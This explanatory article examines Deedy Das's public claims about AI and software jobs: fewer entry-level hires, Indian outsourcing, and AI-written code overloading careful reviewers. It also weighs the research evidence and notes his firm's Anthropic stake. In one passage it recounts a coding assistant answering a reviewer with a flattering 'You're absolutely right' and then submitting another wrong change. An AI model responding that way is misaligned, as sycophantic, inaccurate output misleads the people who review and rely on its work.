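# Deedy Das on AI, software engineering and white-collar jobs

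## Who Deedy Das is and how he came to write about jobs

Deedy Das is a partner at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies. He used to be a software engineer at Facebook and Google. Since 2024 he has commented publicly, mostly on the social network X, on how AI is affecting software engineers and other office workers. News sites in the United States, India and Germany have based articles on several of his posts.

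Das makes three claims, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the other two. The first is that companies will hire fewer beginners and will replace workers wherever a tool does the job more cheaply. The second is that engineers who let AI write their code leave their colleagues to check and repair it. The third is that the AI boom has made a small group of technology workers very rich while most of the others worry about their future. Das has worked in software himself, but his firm owns part of a company that sells the tools he writes about.

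### From engineer to investor

Das grew up between Calcutta and the San Francisco Bay Area and earned two computer science degrees at Cornell University, according to *Deedy Das*, his biography on the Menlo Ventures website. He recalled on The Stack Overflow Podcast's *This dev went from coding at Meta, to search at Google* that he arrived to study physics, dropped it after about six months and finished at the end of 2014. He spent a year at Facebook and then moved to Google, where he worked on sports results and on how the search engine interprets short queries.

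At Facebook, Das wrote code more or less from his first day. At Google, he heard that nobody expected him to be productive for six months, which he thought "absurd". During such a period, a company pays the new engineer's salary while colleagues spend time teaching, and Das later named the cost of training among the reasons startups avoid new graduates.

In 2019 he joined the founding team of Glean, then named Scio, whose product searches a company's internal documents, messages and support tickets. He started as an engineer, then managed engineers, and eventually led Glean Assistant, an AI tool that answers employees' questions from that material. The company grew from fewer than 10 people to more than 300 while he was there and reached a valuation of $2.2 billion, according to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Welcomes New AI Infrastructure Investor Deedy Das* (2024). He told The Stack Overflow Podcast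 that he left because he was doing the same thing every day and had stopped learning much. He had not planned to go into venture capital, which he had thought of as "the dark side".

Menlo announced his hiring as a principal, a rank below partner, on 14 March 2024, and promoted him to partner in September 2025. His public writing was part of the case for the promotion. Menlo Ventures' *Celebrating Deedy Das’ Promotion to Partner* (2025) mentions his more than 200,000 followers on X and 100,000 on LinkedIn, and describes him as someone founders turn to for insight. An investor with a large audience hears about new companies early, so his posts are useful to the firm whatever their subject. His biography lists his subjects as technology, immigration, India and search, and the topic of software jobs involves the first three.

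Das left Glean in early 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. He has written code and managed people who write it, but he has not held an engineering job in the period his recent posts describe. His information about engineering teams in 2026 presumably comes from founders, the companies Menlo backs, and friends.

### How a software team works, and where AI comes in

Suppose an engineer at a bank has to fix a fault in the payments app, whose code many people work on. The engineer changes a copy of the relevant files, tests the result, and submits a pull request, which is a set of code changes that others must check before it joins the product. In the code review, a second engineer reads the changes, asks questions, sends back whatever looks wrong, and finally accepts or refuses the request. Review catches mistakes, helps the team keep track of its own product, and lets beginners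 learn from people who know more. It takes concentration because the reviewer has to understand code that somebody else wrote.

Engineers can use two kinds of AI in this process. A coding assistant suggests or writes code while a person works alongside it, so the engineer at the bank would accept or reject each piece as it appeared. A coding agent takes a whole task and writes, runs and changes code with little supervision. The engineer would describe the fault, and the agent would find the right files, change them, run the tests and perhaps open the pull request too. Both run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on enormous quantities of text and code. The difference matters a lot to the reviewer, who may be the first person to read an agent's code, whereas at least one person has already watched an assistant's code take shape.

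In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compare software work to a three-layer sandwich: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer but the outer two resist automation, so they do not expect mass layoffs. But beginners have usually started in the middle layer, on small, well-specified pieces of code, so they could have a hard time even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the profession as a whole.

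Entry-level hiring, also called junior hiring, is the hiring of new graduates and other people with little or no work experience. It can collapse without any layoffs, because companies can just stop advertising these jobs. Layoff counts would not include that change.

Economists who study these effects often start with AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a job consisted of ten equal tasks and AI could help with six, its exposure would be 60%. Exposure measures only what is technically possible. If engineers finish their work in half the time, their employer might dismiss half of them or ask for twice as much software, and exposure is the same in both cases.

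### Menlo's stake in Anthropic

Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models and sells a coding agent, Claude Code. Menlo invested when Anthropic had no revenue, according to the summary of Latent Space's interview with Das, *Anthropic, Glean & OpenRouter*. Dina (2026) reported in *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* that Menlo raised $3 billion in June 2026, the most in its 50-year history, on the strength of an Anthropic stake worth about $14 billion.

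Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Citing Reuters, Seyfferth (2026) reported on 20 November in *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert* that Menlo held about 1.5% of the company, worth more than $20 billion. A day later, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, put the stake at $25 billion, with Anthropic worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week of trading. The figures are consistent, since 1.5% of $1.6 trillion is $24 billion.

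Das has closer ties to Anthropic than his job title suggests. Menlo Ventures calls him "instrumental" in launching the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund it runs with Anthropic. *Deedy Das*, a speaker biography from the business school INSEAD, lists him as the fund's co-leader. He told The Stack Overflow Podcast that a traditional venture firm makes a few large investments a year, takes a big share of each company and never funds that company's competitors, whereas the Anthology Fund makes many small, early investments. The fund puts startups that build on Anthropic's models in touch with Anthropic, which learns how they use its products. By September 2025 it had backed more than 40 companies.

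Two of Das's own investments also stand to gain when companies hand more of their programming to AI. Menlo Ventures lists among his investments OpenHands, which makes an open-source platform for coding agents, and OpenRouter, which gives developers a gateway to hundreds of AI models from different providers.

All this might bias what Das writes about jobs, even if he is sincere. Most obviously, a forecast that companies will replace workers with cheaper tools is also a forecast of sales for the companies that make the tools. Someone who has put money and years of work into a technology has probably already persuaded himself that it will spread, and Das spends his days with founders who think so too. He also co-wrote a 2025 Menlo market report which found that Anthropic had pulled well ahead of OpenAI among business customers. That finding may well have been correct, but it was also very good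 news for Menlo.

There is a second, less obvious pull. Posts that alarm people travel further than posts that reassure them, and Menlo values his reach.

Das also describes harm that AI tools do, which an advertisement would leave out. In his 2026 posts, he describes engineers exhausted by other people's AI-written code and workers who doubt that their skills are worth anything. He deserves more credit when he says that the tools produce code which colleagues must then repair, because that is a real drawback of the product and admitting it goes against his firm's interest. An investor in Anthropic loses little by saying that engineers fear for their livelihood, since this also implies that AI is very capable.

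### His main statements on jobs

- Early May 2024: in a thread on X, he warns that "winter" is coming for software engineering careers.
- November 2024: he posts about software engineers who draw a salary and do very little work.
- February 2026: he tells The New York Times that AI will take over work that companies now outsource to India.
- 16 May 2026: he describes on X a frenetic mood in San Francisco and a wide gap between the newly rich and everyone else.
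- 20–21 June 2026: he writes that AI-generated code is pushing many engineers into an identity crisis.

The first of these came about seven weeks after Menlo announced his hiring. Vaishnavi (2024) covered it on the morning of 2 May, Indian time, in *'Winter is coming for tech engineering', influencer's big warning and tips*. Das made the outsourcing remark to two reporters, Myers and Mozur, and the others on X. Myers and Mozur's article appeared in the last week of February, since it mentions an event of 22 February and Newsreel Asia's *AI Threat Looms Over India’s IT Jobs Boom* (2026) summarised it on the 28th. Das wrote both of the 2026 posts on weekends. Business Insider's *There's no joy in Silicon Valley these days, Menlo Ventures partner says* (2026) quotes a reply to the May post that the blogger Packy McCormick wrote on a Saturday. Spirlet (2026) covered the June post the following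 Monday in *Software engineers are facing an 'identity crisis bordering on depression'*.

### What kind of evidence the posts are

Das writes as people do on X, quickly and without footnotes, and he often mixes different kinds of claim in a single post. The San Francisco post, which Moontower's *phantom zone* reprints at length, contains a number (about 10,000 people with fortunes well above $20 million), an anecdote (a founder friend who will not sell his company), and many sentences about what "everyone" or "many" people feel. Somebody could check the number against share prices and staff lists. The anecdote shows that one such founder exists. The best support for the claims about feelings is the response to the post. Moontower's writer, who intensely disliked the attitudes in it, assumed that anyone near financial or technology circles on X had already seen it. A post that spreads so far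 has probably described a mood many readers recognise, though they may still be wrong about its causes.

Another weakness of his forecasts is that they seldom include a date. He said he was surprised that the change to the Indian jobs had not come faster, "but it will", and without a date, a slow year can't prove him wrong.

Das can delete his posts on X at any time, and many people meet them only in press reports, which shorten them and often cut his caveats first. Das labelled his figure of 10,000 a "back of the envelope AI estimation", which seems to mean he asked an AI model for a rough guess. The Decoder's *AI made a tiny slice of Silicon Valley filthy rich* opens with the same figure as a plain fact. A few lines later it attributes the figure to Das, but without his label. The article also puts a claim about 75 newly rich OpenAI employees in the middle of its paraphrase of Das, although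 that claim does not appear in the post as Moontower reprinted it.

Vaishnavi's report on the 2024 thread similarly stops just before Das admits that he has no good answers and that many people disagree with him. Business Today's *'Tech winter looms'* (2024), published three days later, includes those words. It also shares whole sentences with Vaishnavi's report, so the two are hardly independent sources for the rest of the thread. They quote its passages in different orders, so readers can't tell from them which reason Das put first.

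The press has been no more careful about his interest in the matter. Both Indian reports of 2024 introduce him as a "tech influencer" and mention neither Menlo nor Anthropic. The New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *Code red for India’s coders* (2026) describes Menlo as an investment firm that "closely tracks AI". It also reports that India's largest outsourcing firms have signed deals with Anthropic, but does not mention that Menlo owns part of Anthropic.

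## Why he expects fewer entry-level jobs and cheaper replacements

### The 2024 thread

In his May 2024 thread warning about a "winter", Das gave five reasons for pessimism. Only one was AI, and he introduced it with the words "It's not there yet".

Another reason was the cost of training new graduates, which discourages startups from hiring them. A startup recovers that cost only if the graduate stays, and one that might run out of money next year gains little from someone who won't be productive until then. Das made an exception for subjects, such as AI, that graduates know better than their older colleagues.

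Large technology companies used to hire many beginners. Das attributed much of this to their steady growth of about 20% a year. A company growing at that rate doubles in just under four years, so it can hire people before it needs them and train them in the meantime. Das wrote that these companies now "realize revenue doesn't come for free anymore". He also thought that companies in general wanted to be small and efficient, "not large and IBM-like".

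Vaishnavi quotes another reason, related to customers. Although his job as a venture investor is to find remaining opportunities, Das saw "less and less whitespace" for software to improve people's lives, since they already spent so much more time with technology than in 2000.

He also wrote that AI was "slowly and steadily eating away at jobs humans used to do" and that LLMs would only write more code over time. He listed this separately from training costs, but AI also makes those costs harder to recover. According to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), new engineers used to spend their first 12 to 18 months on standard code, tests and routine debugging while a mentor taught them the company's systems. The work was dull but useful, so it covered part of the cost of training them. An employer that gives this work to AI still has to teach the beginner and gets less in return.

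Das expected people to leave software "for a bit" and come back in "the next boom cycle", but he could not see the field returning to "its heyday". That implies the next peak will be lower than the last one. He didn't say whether he meant the number of jobs, the pay or the ease of finding work, and as usual he gave no date, so this part of the forecast is much harder to test than the part about new graduates.

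Business Today printed two replies. One reader agreed that learning to code no longer guaranteed a six-figure salary, but expected another boom. The other told computer science students to carry on, because AI could not write novel code and would not replace "true software engineering" for at least a century. The claim about novel code now looks less plausible. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the length of the tasks AI models complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every three months since 2024. The same reader conceded that AI would reduce the need for simple scripts, copied code and routine configuration. Beginners do a lot of that work, so the concession supports Das's view that there will be fewer entry-level jobs.

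### The cheaper tool and Indian outsourcing

Early in 2026, Das told The New York Times that AI would take over the work of India's outsourcing industry, which employs more than six million people. "Markets are pretty efficient", he said in the version The Star reprinted, so a tool that does a job more cheaply "will be adopted".

A cheaper tool can replace a person only if it does the work about as well and the client can switch without spending more than it saves. Even then, jobs disappear only if clients want roughly the same amount of work as before.

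Hunar.AI, a small company in Gurugram, near New Delhi, seems to meet all these conditions. It began as an ordinary recruitment business with 65 people telephoning job applicants. DT Next's *India's giant outsourcing sector now at the mercy of AI*, a fuller reprint of the same article, describes how the company used more than 4 million minutes of recorded calls to train chatbots that now make the calls. It has 45 recruiters left, and its founder, Krishna Khandelwal, expects 25 or fewer even as the business grows. Screening calls are repetitive, a client can try the service on a few vacancies, and cheaper calls don't create more vacancies. Khandelwal also estimates that his company has eliminated 1,000 jobs in human resources, but this is less reliable than his own staff figures because he is selling the product.

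Tata Consultancy Services, a big contractor and one of India's largest employers, has 580,000 staff, over 20,000 fewer than at its peak in 2022. That is a fall of 3% to 4% in about four years, far too small for wholesale replacement. Measuring from the 2022 peak also makes Das's case look stronger, because the company hired 100,000 people that year, when American technology hiring peaked too.

Clients can't easily replace these contractors with a software subscription. The contractors have long relationships with multinationals and know how to manage their sprawling systems. A client that dropped its contractor would need someone else who understood the code and would take responsibility for its faults. The contractors can also sell AI themselves. In January, Tata reported that its AI services were bringing in $1.8 billion a year.

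None of this protects beginners. Tata can shrink by 3% without dismissing anyone if it hires fewer people than leave. Its main rival, Infosys, has also slowed hiring. The dean of RD Engineering College in Ghaziabad said that about 85% of graduates used to have jobs when they finished, compared with 75% in the past two years. Nearly 100 students there took a ten-day course with a British background-check company, which offered jobs to about ten of them. One college proves little, but its experience fits an industry that keeps its staff and hires fewer beginners.

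Das was surprised that the change had not come faster, which should perhaps have made him doubt his premise. If clients in an efficient market had not yet adopted the tool, it probably wasn't cheaper once they included the cost of switching, checking its work and tolerating mistakes. Indian wages are also low, so a tool that undercuts an engineer in California may still cost more than an engineer in Hyderabad. On 22 February, Citrini Research, an American analytics company, published a scenario in which a coding agent in 2028 costs little more than the electricity it uses, and Indian technology shares plunged. At that price no wage could compete, and clients would stay with their contractors only because of quality, trust and the trouble of switching.

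Employers may also draw a different conclusion from the same facts. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI could do. The employers realized they had underestimated how much white-collar work it could automate, but they did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of roles and more spending on training.

### What has happened to entry-level hiring

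Das's claim about new graduates has held up better, at least as a description. SignalFire, a venture firm like Menlo, tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. It found that hiring of new graduates was about 65% lower than in 2019 at twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, and about 76% lower at early-stage startups. Yet the large companies hired only 11% fewer engineers than in 2019, and the startups hired 7% more.

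Using 2019 as the baseline keeps the pandemic hiring boom out of the comparison, but the boom's after-effects still influence it. The boom left a large pool of experienced workers, and SignalFire found more of them per opening than at any time in the past decade. The firm also presents founding a company as the new entry-level job, a conclusion that serves its interests as an investor in new companies.

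*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) also reports a relative fall of 14–15% in vacancies for junior software developers, compared with senior ones, in the 12 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The study covered almost all online vacancies in the United States. It counted jobs asking for three years' experience or less as junior and those asking for four or more as senior. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in junior vacancies with the change in senior ones, so it would not detect a 30% fall in both. There was no such relative drop in junior vacancies in mechanical engineering, where AI can do less of the work.

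The gap opened almost at once, which is a little suspicious because few companies could have reorganised their programming around a chatbot within weeks. But companies can rewrite a job advertisement quickly, and some may have acted on what they expected AI to do.

Employers also began asking for more experience under the same job titles. The junior vacancies that remained put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, and Westby and colleagues found no sign that specialist AI skills made juniors more employable in general. Das's exception for graduates who know about AI may therefore have helped fewer people than he thought. That could be changing. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a survey in which 35% of entry-level advertisements required AI skills. It also cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that in May 2026 people with at least ten years'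 experience sent 30% of applications for entry-level jobs, more than any other group.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company for American employers. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million employees, with occupations sorted into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown like the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

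By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes from slower hiring rather than dismissals. It appears mainly in occupations where people get AI to do tasks for them, and much less where they use it as a helper, according to usage data from Anthropic, in which Menlo has a stake.

The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Two of Das's reasons, slower growth at the technology giants and a shortage of ideas for new software, can't easily explain why fewer young people work in customer support at other companies. AI and the cost of training could both apply across the economy.

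The 19% figure is less certain than it looks. When the researchers allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Either something else has hurt graduates, or AI is good at what colleges teach. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. For 2022 to 2024, the gap is 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in a national census survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. But the two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, the sectors Das writes about most.

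Unemployment figures are less alarming. The New York Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, publishes the rate for graduates aged 22 to 27. That rate rose from 5.3% to 5.7% at the end of 2025 and has since fallen to 5.2%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, because they thought AI use might by then be wide enough for an effect to show. They found no significant rise, whether they compared recent graduates with older ones or with young people who had no degree. The result was the same when they included people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job.

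However, a graduate working in a café counts as employed. In the same New York Fed update, 42.5% of recent graduates had jobs that don't normally require a degree. Unemployment is also higher than average in computing subjects. Ngo (2026), in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, gives 7% for computer science and 7.8% for computer engineering, against 5.6% for all recent graduates. The rates by subject use 2024 data. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported in September that some graduates, especially in computer science, faced a job market as hard as in a major recession.

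The slowdown may extend well beyond recent graduates. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report in which the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if 2005–19 growth had continued. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The 1.5 million estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

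### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

ChatGPT's effects are hard to measure because the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates eight months before its release. While borrowing was nearly free, technology companies could pay people to build products that might earn money years later, and many hired too many people during the pandemic. By SignalFire's count, hiring at the twelve large companies peaked in 2022 at 63% above its 2019 level and crashed in early 2023. Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, so anyone who simply compares the years before and after ChatGPT will also attribute the end of the hiring boom to AI.

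A hiring freeze hurts beginners most because other workers already have jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that slow hiring is the main problem for young graduates. Employers are hiring less in every industry, including those that employ few graduates, and the information sector employs only 2.3% of working young graduates.

Frank and colleagues make the strongest case against AI as the original cause. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation, and found that it began rising in occupations exposed to AI in early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT came out. Once they allowed for interest rates, the release of ChatGPT added almost nothing to the explanation. New graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, so they also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were less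 likely than earlier ones to enter exposed jobs, and that gap also appeared before ChatGPT. But the career histories stop in December 2024, so they miss the later spread of coding agents.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trouble started early, but they don't think that explains the later years. Exposed jobs for young people boomed during the pandemic, then fell by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones. About 13 of those points only undid the boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 took the jobs below their pre-boom position, and the decline continued after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference to their estimate. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how high interest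 rates affect software startups.

Young graduates' unemployment has risen only from 3.1% to 3.7% since the pandemic, and New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of that rise to remote work, The Daily Upside reported. They say managers find it hard to train and mentor people they rarely meet. If they are right, their finding supports Das's point about the cost of training but weakens his case on AI.

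Studies of employers that use AI disagree about its effect on hiring. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that firms adopting AI cut junior employment relative to senior, mainly by hiring fewer juniors. Frank and colleagues cite analyses of job advertisements that find no reduction in hiring where AI adoption is highest. However, a thriving company may buy AI and hire more people in the same year, which would hide any harm from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Danish and American studies that find no discernible link between AI and total employment, but this is weak evidence against Das's claim about beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so their employment could fall sharply without much effect on the total.

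LeadDev's *What happens when "learn to code" fails a generation?* (2025) reports a survey of more than 880 engineering leaders, 54% of whom expected, as Das does, a long-term reduction in junior developer jobs. In the Indeed figures for May 2026, advertisements for senior jobs were up 14.7% on the year before, while those for entry-level jobs were down 7.5%. If a general reluctance to hire were the only problem, entry-level openings should recover along with the rest. The figures cover all occupations and only one year, but they look more like the lasting change Das predicted than the end of a slump.

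## How he says AI-written code divides engineering teams

### The ghost engineers of 2024

In November 2024, Das wrote on X about employed software engineers who did very little work. Yegor Denisov-Blanch, a Stanford University researcher, published figures on the same subject. According to Indie Hackers' *Who's writing the code?*, a "viral tweet" by Das inspired part of that research, an estimate of how much companies could save by dismissing such engineers. Das therefore seems to have posted first, without drawing on the Stanford figures.

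Denisov-Blanch announced that about 9.5% of software engineers "do virtually nothing". He called them ghost engineers and defined them as people whose output is below a tenth of the median engineer's. According to 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?*, hundreds of companies gave his team access to their private code, the work of more than 50,000 engineers. An algorithm graded each engineer's commits, which are saved batches of changes. For each commit, it estimated how an experienced reviewer would judge the difficulty of the problem, the hours needed to write the code, and how easy the code would be to maintain.

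The researchers built the algorithm to match ten Java experts' ratings of only 70 commits, according to *Ghost Engineers* on yieldcode.blog. Dmitry Kudryavtsev, the engineer who wrote the post, complained that only three of the ten were working engineers. The others were managers and executives, who may not have written code for years. The study had also not been peer reviewed.

By this measure, 14% of remote engineers were ghosts, compared with 9% of those who worked partly from home and 6% of those who worked in the office. The most productive engineers were also more often remote. Bilic Arar reports in *About 10% of developers ‘do virtually nothing’* that 58% of the ghosts made fewer than three commits a month, while the other 42% made trivial changes, such as altering a single character. Indie Hackers mistakenly applied the 58% figure to all engineers.

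The savings estimate is hard to believe. Indie Hackers puts the savings at $465 billion a year for 12 companies that Das mentioned, but at only $90 billion for the whole world. At $300,000 per engineer, $465 billion would pay about 1.5 million ghost engineers at those 12 companies alone. The larger figure may be a gain in the companies' market value instead.

Much of what engineers do also doesn't show up in commits. Kudryavtsev had spent weeks improving his employer's interviews and had trained new colleagues without committing a line of code. He had also worked with engineers who found ways to save their companies millions of dollars a month on cloud computing, but left somebody else to change the setting. When 404 Media raised this problem, Denisov-Blanch said he asked employers about the suspected ghosts. Sometimes they told him "they're fine", and he could exclude those people. That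 helps only if managers know what their engineers do. The companies had also volunteered for a project that advertised possible cost savings, so they may have had more idle staff than most.

This claim was about idle staff, not AI, but it helps explain why Das's later complaint is hard to check with the same tools. An algorithm that estimates how long code would take to write by hand can identify someone who writes almost nothing, but it might give an excellent score to someone who submits thousands of lines of AI-written code without reading it.

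### The "lazy" and the "craftsmen"

Das described that engineer in June 2026, and *Developers Are Having an Identity Crisis* (Phoenix, 2026) retells the post. In this account, "lazy" engineers give an AI tool a ticket, which is a task description in the team's tracking software, and submit the code without reading or testing it. If a reviewer comments on the pull request, they ask AI for the answer. They also use AI to answer chat messages and write their notes for the daily team meeting. The clever ones are rewarded as long as nobody notices, and some quietly hold several jobs.

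"The entire burden of review falls on the craftsman", Das wrote in a passage quoted by Spirlet. Das describes "craftsmen" who each have fifteen pull requests waiting. When one of them reads a change properly and explains what is wrong with it, the reply is a cheerful "You're absolutely right" with another wrong change. A pull request of 20,000 lines arrives the next morning. Bugs reach customers, nobody seems to care, and eventually the craftsman gives up.

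An author who has never read the code can't answer the reviewer's questions about it. The author also learns nothing from the comments, so the next pull request is no better.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a study in which Anthropic's researchers gave engineers a task using a software library that was new to them. Those with AI help were slightly faster, though the difference could have been chance, but scored 17% lower on a subsequent quiz about the library. They did worst on questions about finding and fixing faults. Engineers who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who just had it write code, so heavy use of AI need not make an engineer "lazy" in Das's sense.

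Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also noted that engineers can end up helping co-workers with half-finished software that the co-workers had "vibe coded", meaning they had described a program to an AI system and let it write the code. This is close to what Das describes, though the researchers showed only that it happens, not how often.

### Why the work piles up at review

AI can write code many times faster than a person, but if people still check it, they can check only so much in a week. Suppose a team submits 20 pull requests a week, each takes an hour to review, and two careful engineers split the reviewing equally. Each spends 10 hours a week on it. If the number of pull requests rises by 27.2%, to about 25.4 a week, each reviewer spends about 12.7 hours.

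All the numbers are invented except the 27.2% increase. Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps businesses track their engineering work, found that increase in merged pull requests (the ones that teams accept) in a study of more than 500 developers.

An extra 2.7 hours a week would annoy most people but not make them despair. The situation Das describes would also require harder reviews or fewer reviewers. If each review took an hour and a half because the author couldn't explain the code, the two reviewers would each spend about 19 hours a week on reviews. If one of them then gave up and approved everything unread, the other would have a full-time job of 38 hours a week just reviewing code.

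Reviews may be getting harder, because pull requests seem to be getting longer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. After developers adopted agents that work alongside them, such as Claude Code, they wrote 741% more lines of code but submitted only 65% more pull requests. That works out to about five times as many lines per pull request. This is a rough measure of review work, since not every line goes through a pull request and reviewers can skim some kinds of code.

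Much less of the extra work reached users. The same agents raised the number of releases, the finished versions a project publishes, by 20%. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180% and releases by 30% from the combined effects of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. More new apps appeared in some of the big app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

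Demirer and colleagues think human work, such as review, is a bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, it can't at all, just as extra wheels can't make up for a shortage of car bodies.

Their model gives a formula for each stage of the work. Let A be the amount of AI-written code and H the human effort spent on it, weighted equally for simplicity. Output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), which equals 1 when A and H are both 1. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because the same people still have to deal with the code. Different weights would change this limit, but there would still be one.

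The study has weaknesses as a test of Das's claim. Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. This avoids a comparison group that includes secret AI users, but developers may adopt an agent just as they start a large project. The researchers also didn't time reviews or record who did them, so their results can't show that the burden of reviewing falls on a few careful people. They relied mainly on public code and didn't cover software that companies build for internal use, while Das says the trouble is typical of large, older companies, where much of the code is private.

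An earlier estimate of the extra code is far smaller. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30 million commits by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States and had raised programmers' output by 3.6%. At that rate, the two reviewers in the illustration would each have only about 20 more minutes of work a week. The estimate is an average that includes people who used little or no AI, and it predates the wide use of coding agents, so it doesn't contradict the larger figures for people who adopted them.

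As the number of pull requests grows, there may be fewer people to review them. Scientific American cites a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper indicating that AI can lead open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less time managing projects. Managing a project includes reviewing other people's contributions.

Employers have made matters worse through tokenmaxxing, the practice of pushing staff to use as much AI as possible. They often measure use in tokens, the units of text that models process. An engineer who has an agent write the same feature three times uses many tokens, and so looks more productive than a colleague who spends the afternoon finding the fault in it and may use almost none.

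The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026) summarises a Business Insider series that followed the tokenmaxxing craze from early May. It describes the craze collapsing almost as fast as it arrived. If that is right, Das may have written his post when the craze was near its worst. But a company that drops its token targets will still reward volume if it keeps counting merged pull requests or closed tickets.

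### Whether "most" engineers are in crisis

Das wrote, without citing a survey, that "most software engineers are facing an identity crisis bordering on depression". He also said that many companies use AI successfully in software development, and that the problem "tends to happen in bigger companies that are 10+yrs old" with a wide range of talent. This is a much narrower claim than "most", although such companies employ many engineers.

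His two groups don't fit the word well either. He describes the craftsmen as exhausted, while the lazy engineers seem fairly comfortable. If most engineers were craftsmen, they could share the reviewing and each would have less to do. Das could answer that a few people with coding agents can now produce more code than a whole team can review, or that lazy engineers are unhappy too. Either is possible, but he would need evidence about how many engineers belong to each group.

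The Multitudes study comes closest to measuring the strain. Besides the rise in merged pull requests, it found 19.6% more out-of-hours commits, or code submitted outside an engineer's normal schedule. Lauren Peate, the founder of Multitudes, warned that such work can lead to burnout. Her interviews suggested that engineers felt pressure to do more because businesses expected more of them in the AI era.

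That doesn't prove that AI caused the change. The figure is also less alarming if commits in general grew as fast as merged pull requests, because the share that engineers made out of hours would then have fallen by about 6%. The count also doesn't measure how long anyone worked. Ten commits might take a whole evening or half an hour, and an agent can finish a task while its user is at dinner.

The Berkeley researchers did find that staff at an American technology company took on more tasks, worked faster and worked longer hours after they adopted AI. Some gave the AI instructions during lunch and meetings, and found their breaks less refreshing. The company had not required anyone to use AI, so getting rid of tokenmaxxing might not be enough to prevent overwork. However, the study covered only one company, and working through lunch is much less serious than depression.

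Other evidence about AI's effect on work is more positive. Google's DORA team, which studies how companies build and deliver software, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for a 2025 report. Of these, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% said it had made them more productive. Das was not writing about productivity, however, and people can be productive but unhappy. The report also found that teams using more AI had to withdraw or patch released software more often, which supports his remark about bugs.

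Das's picture of worn-out experts is also in tension with *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026), an essay on developers' working conditions. It argues that the developers who benefit from AI tools tend to be more senior and to come from richer countries. But senior engineers could gain in pay or security and still lose the part of the job they enjoyed.

There is reasonable evidence that AI has increased the amount of code to review, and some evidence that it has lengthened the working day. None of this comes close to showing that most software engineers are in an identity crisis.

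### The replies

Phoenix agreed that the crisis was real but disagreed that there are two kinds of people. In his view, the "lazy" engineers are mostly doing what their bosses encouraged by telling everyone to use more AI and then counting merged pull requests. Craftsmen who get no credit for reading code carefully become "lazy" without deciding to, as they eventually stop and let AI review the AI's code.

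He blames the divide on AI making code almost effortless to write while careful checking takes as much work as before. Writing code used to take the most work, and people understood their code because they typed it slowly. Now companies leave the checking to whoever still does it. Another commenter, Edgar Kussberg, called each unchecked change a "tax" on a company's best people.

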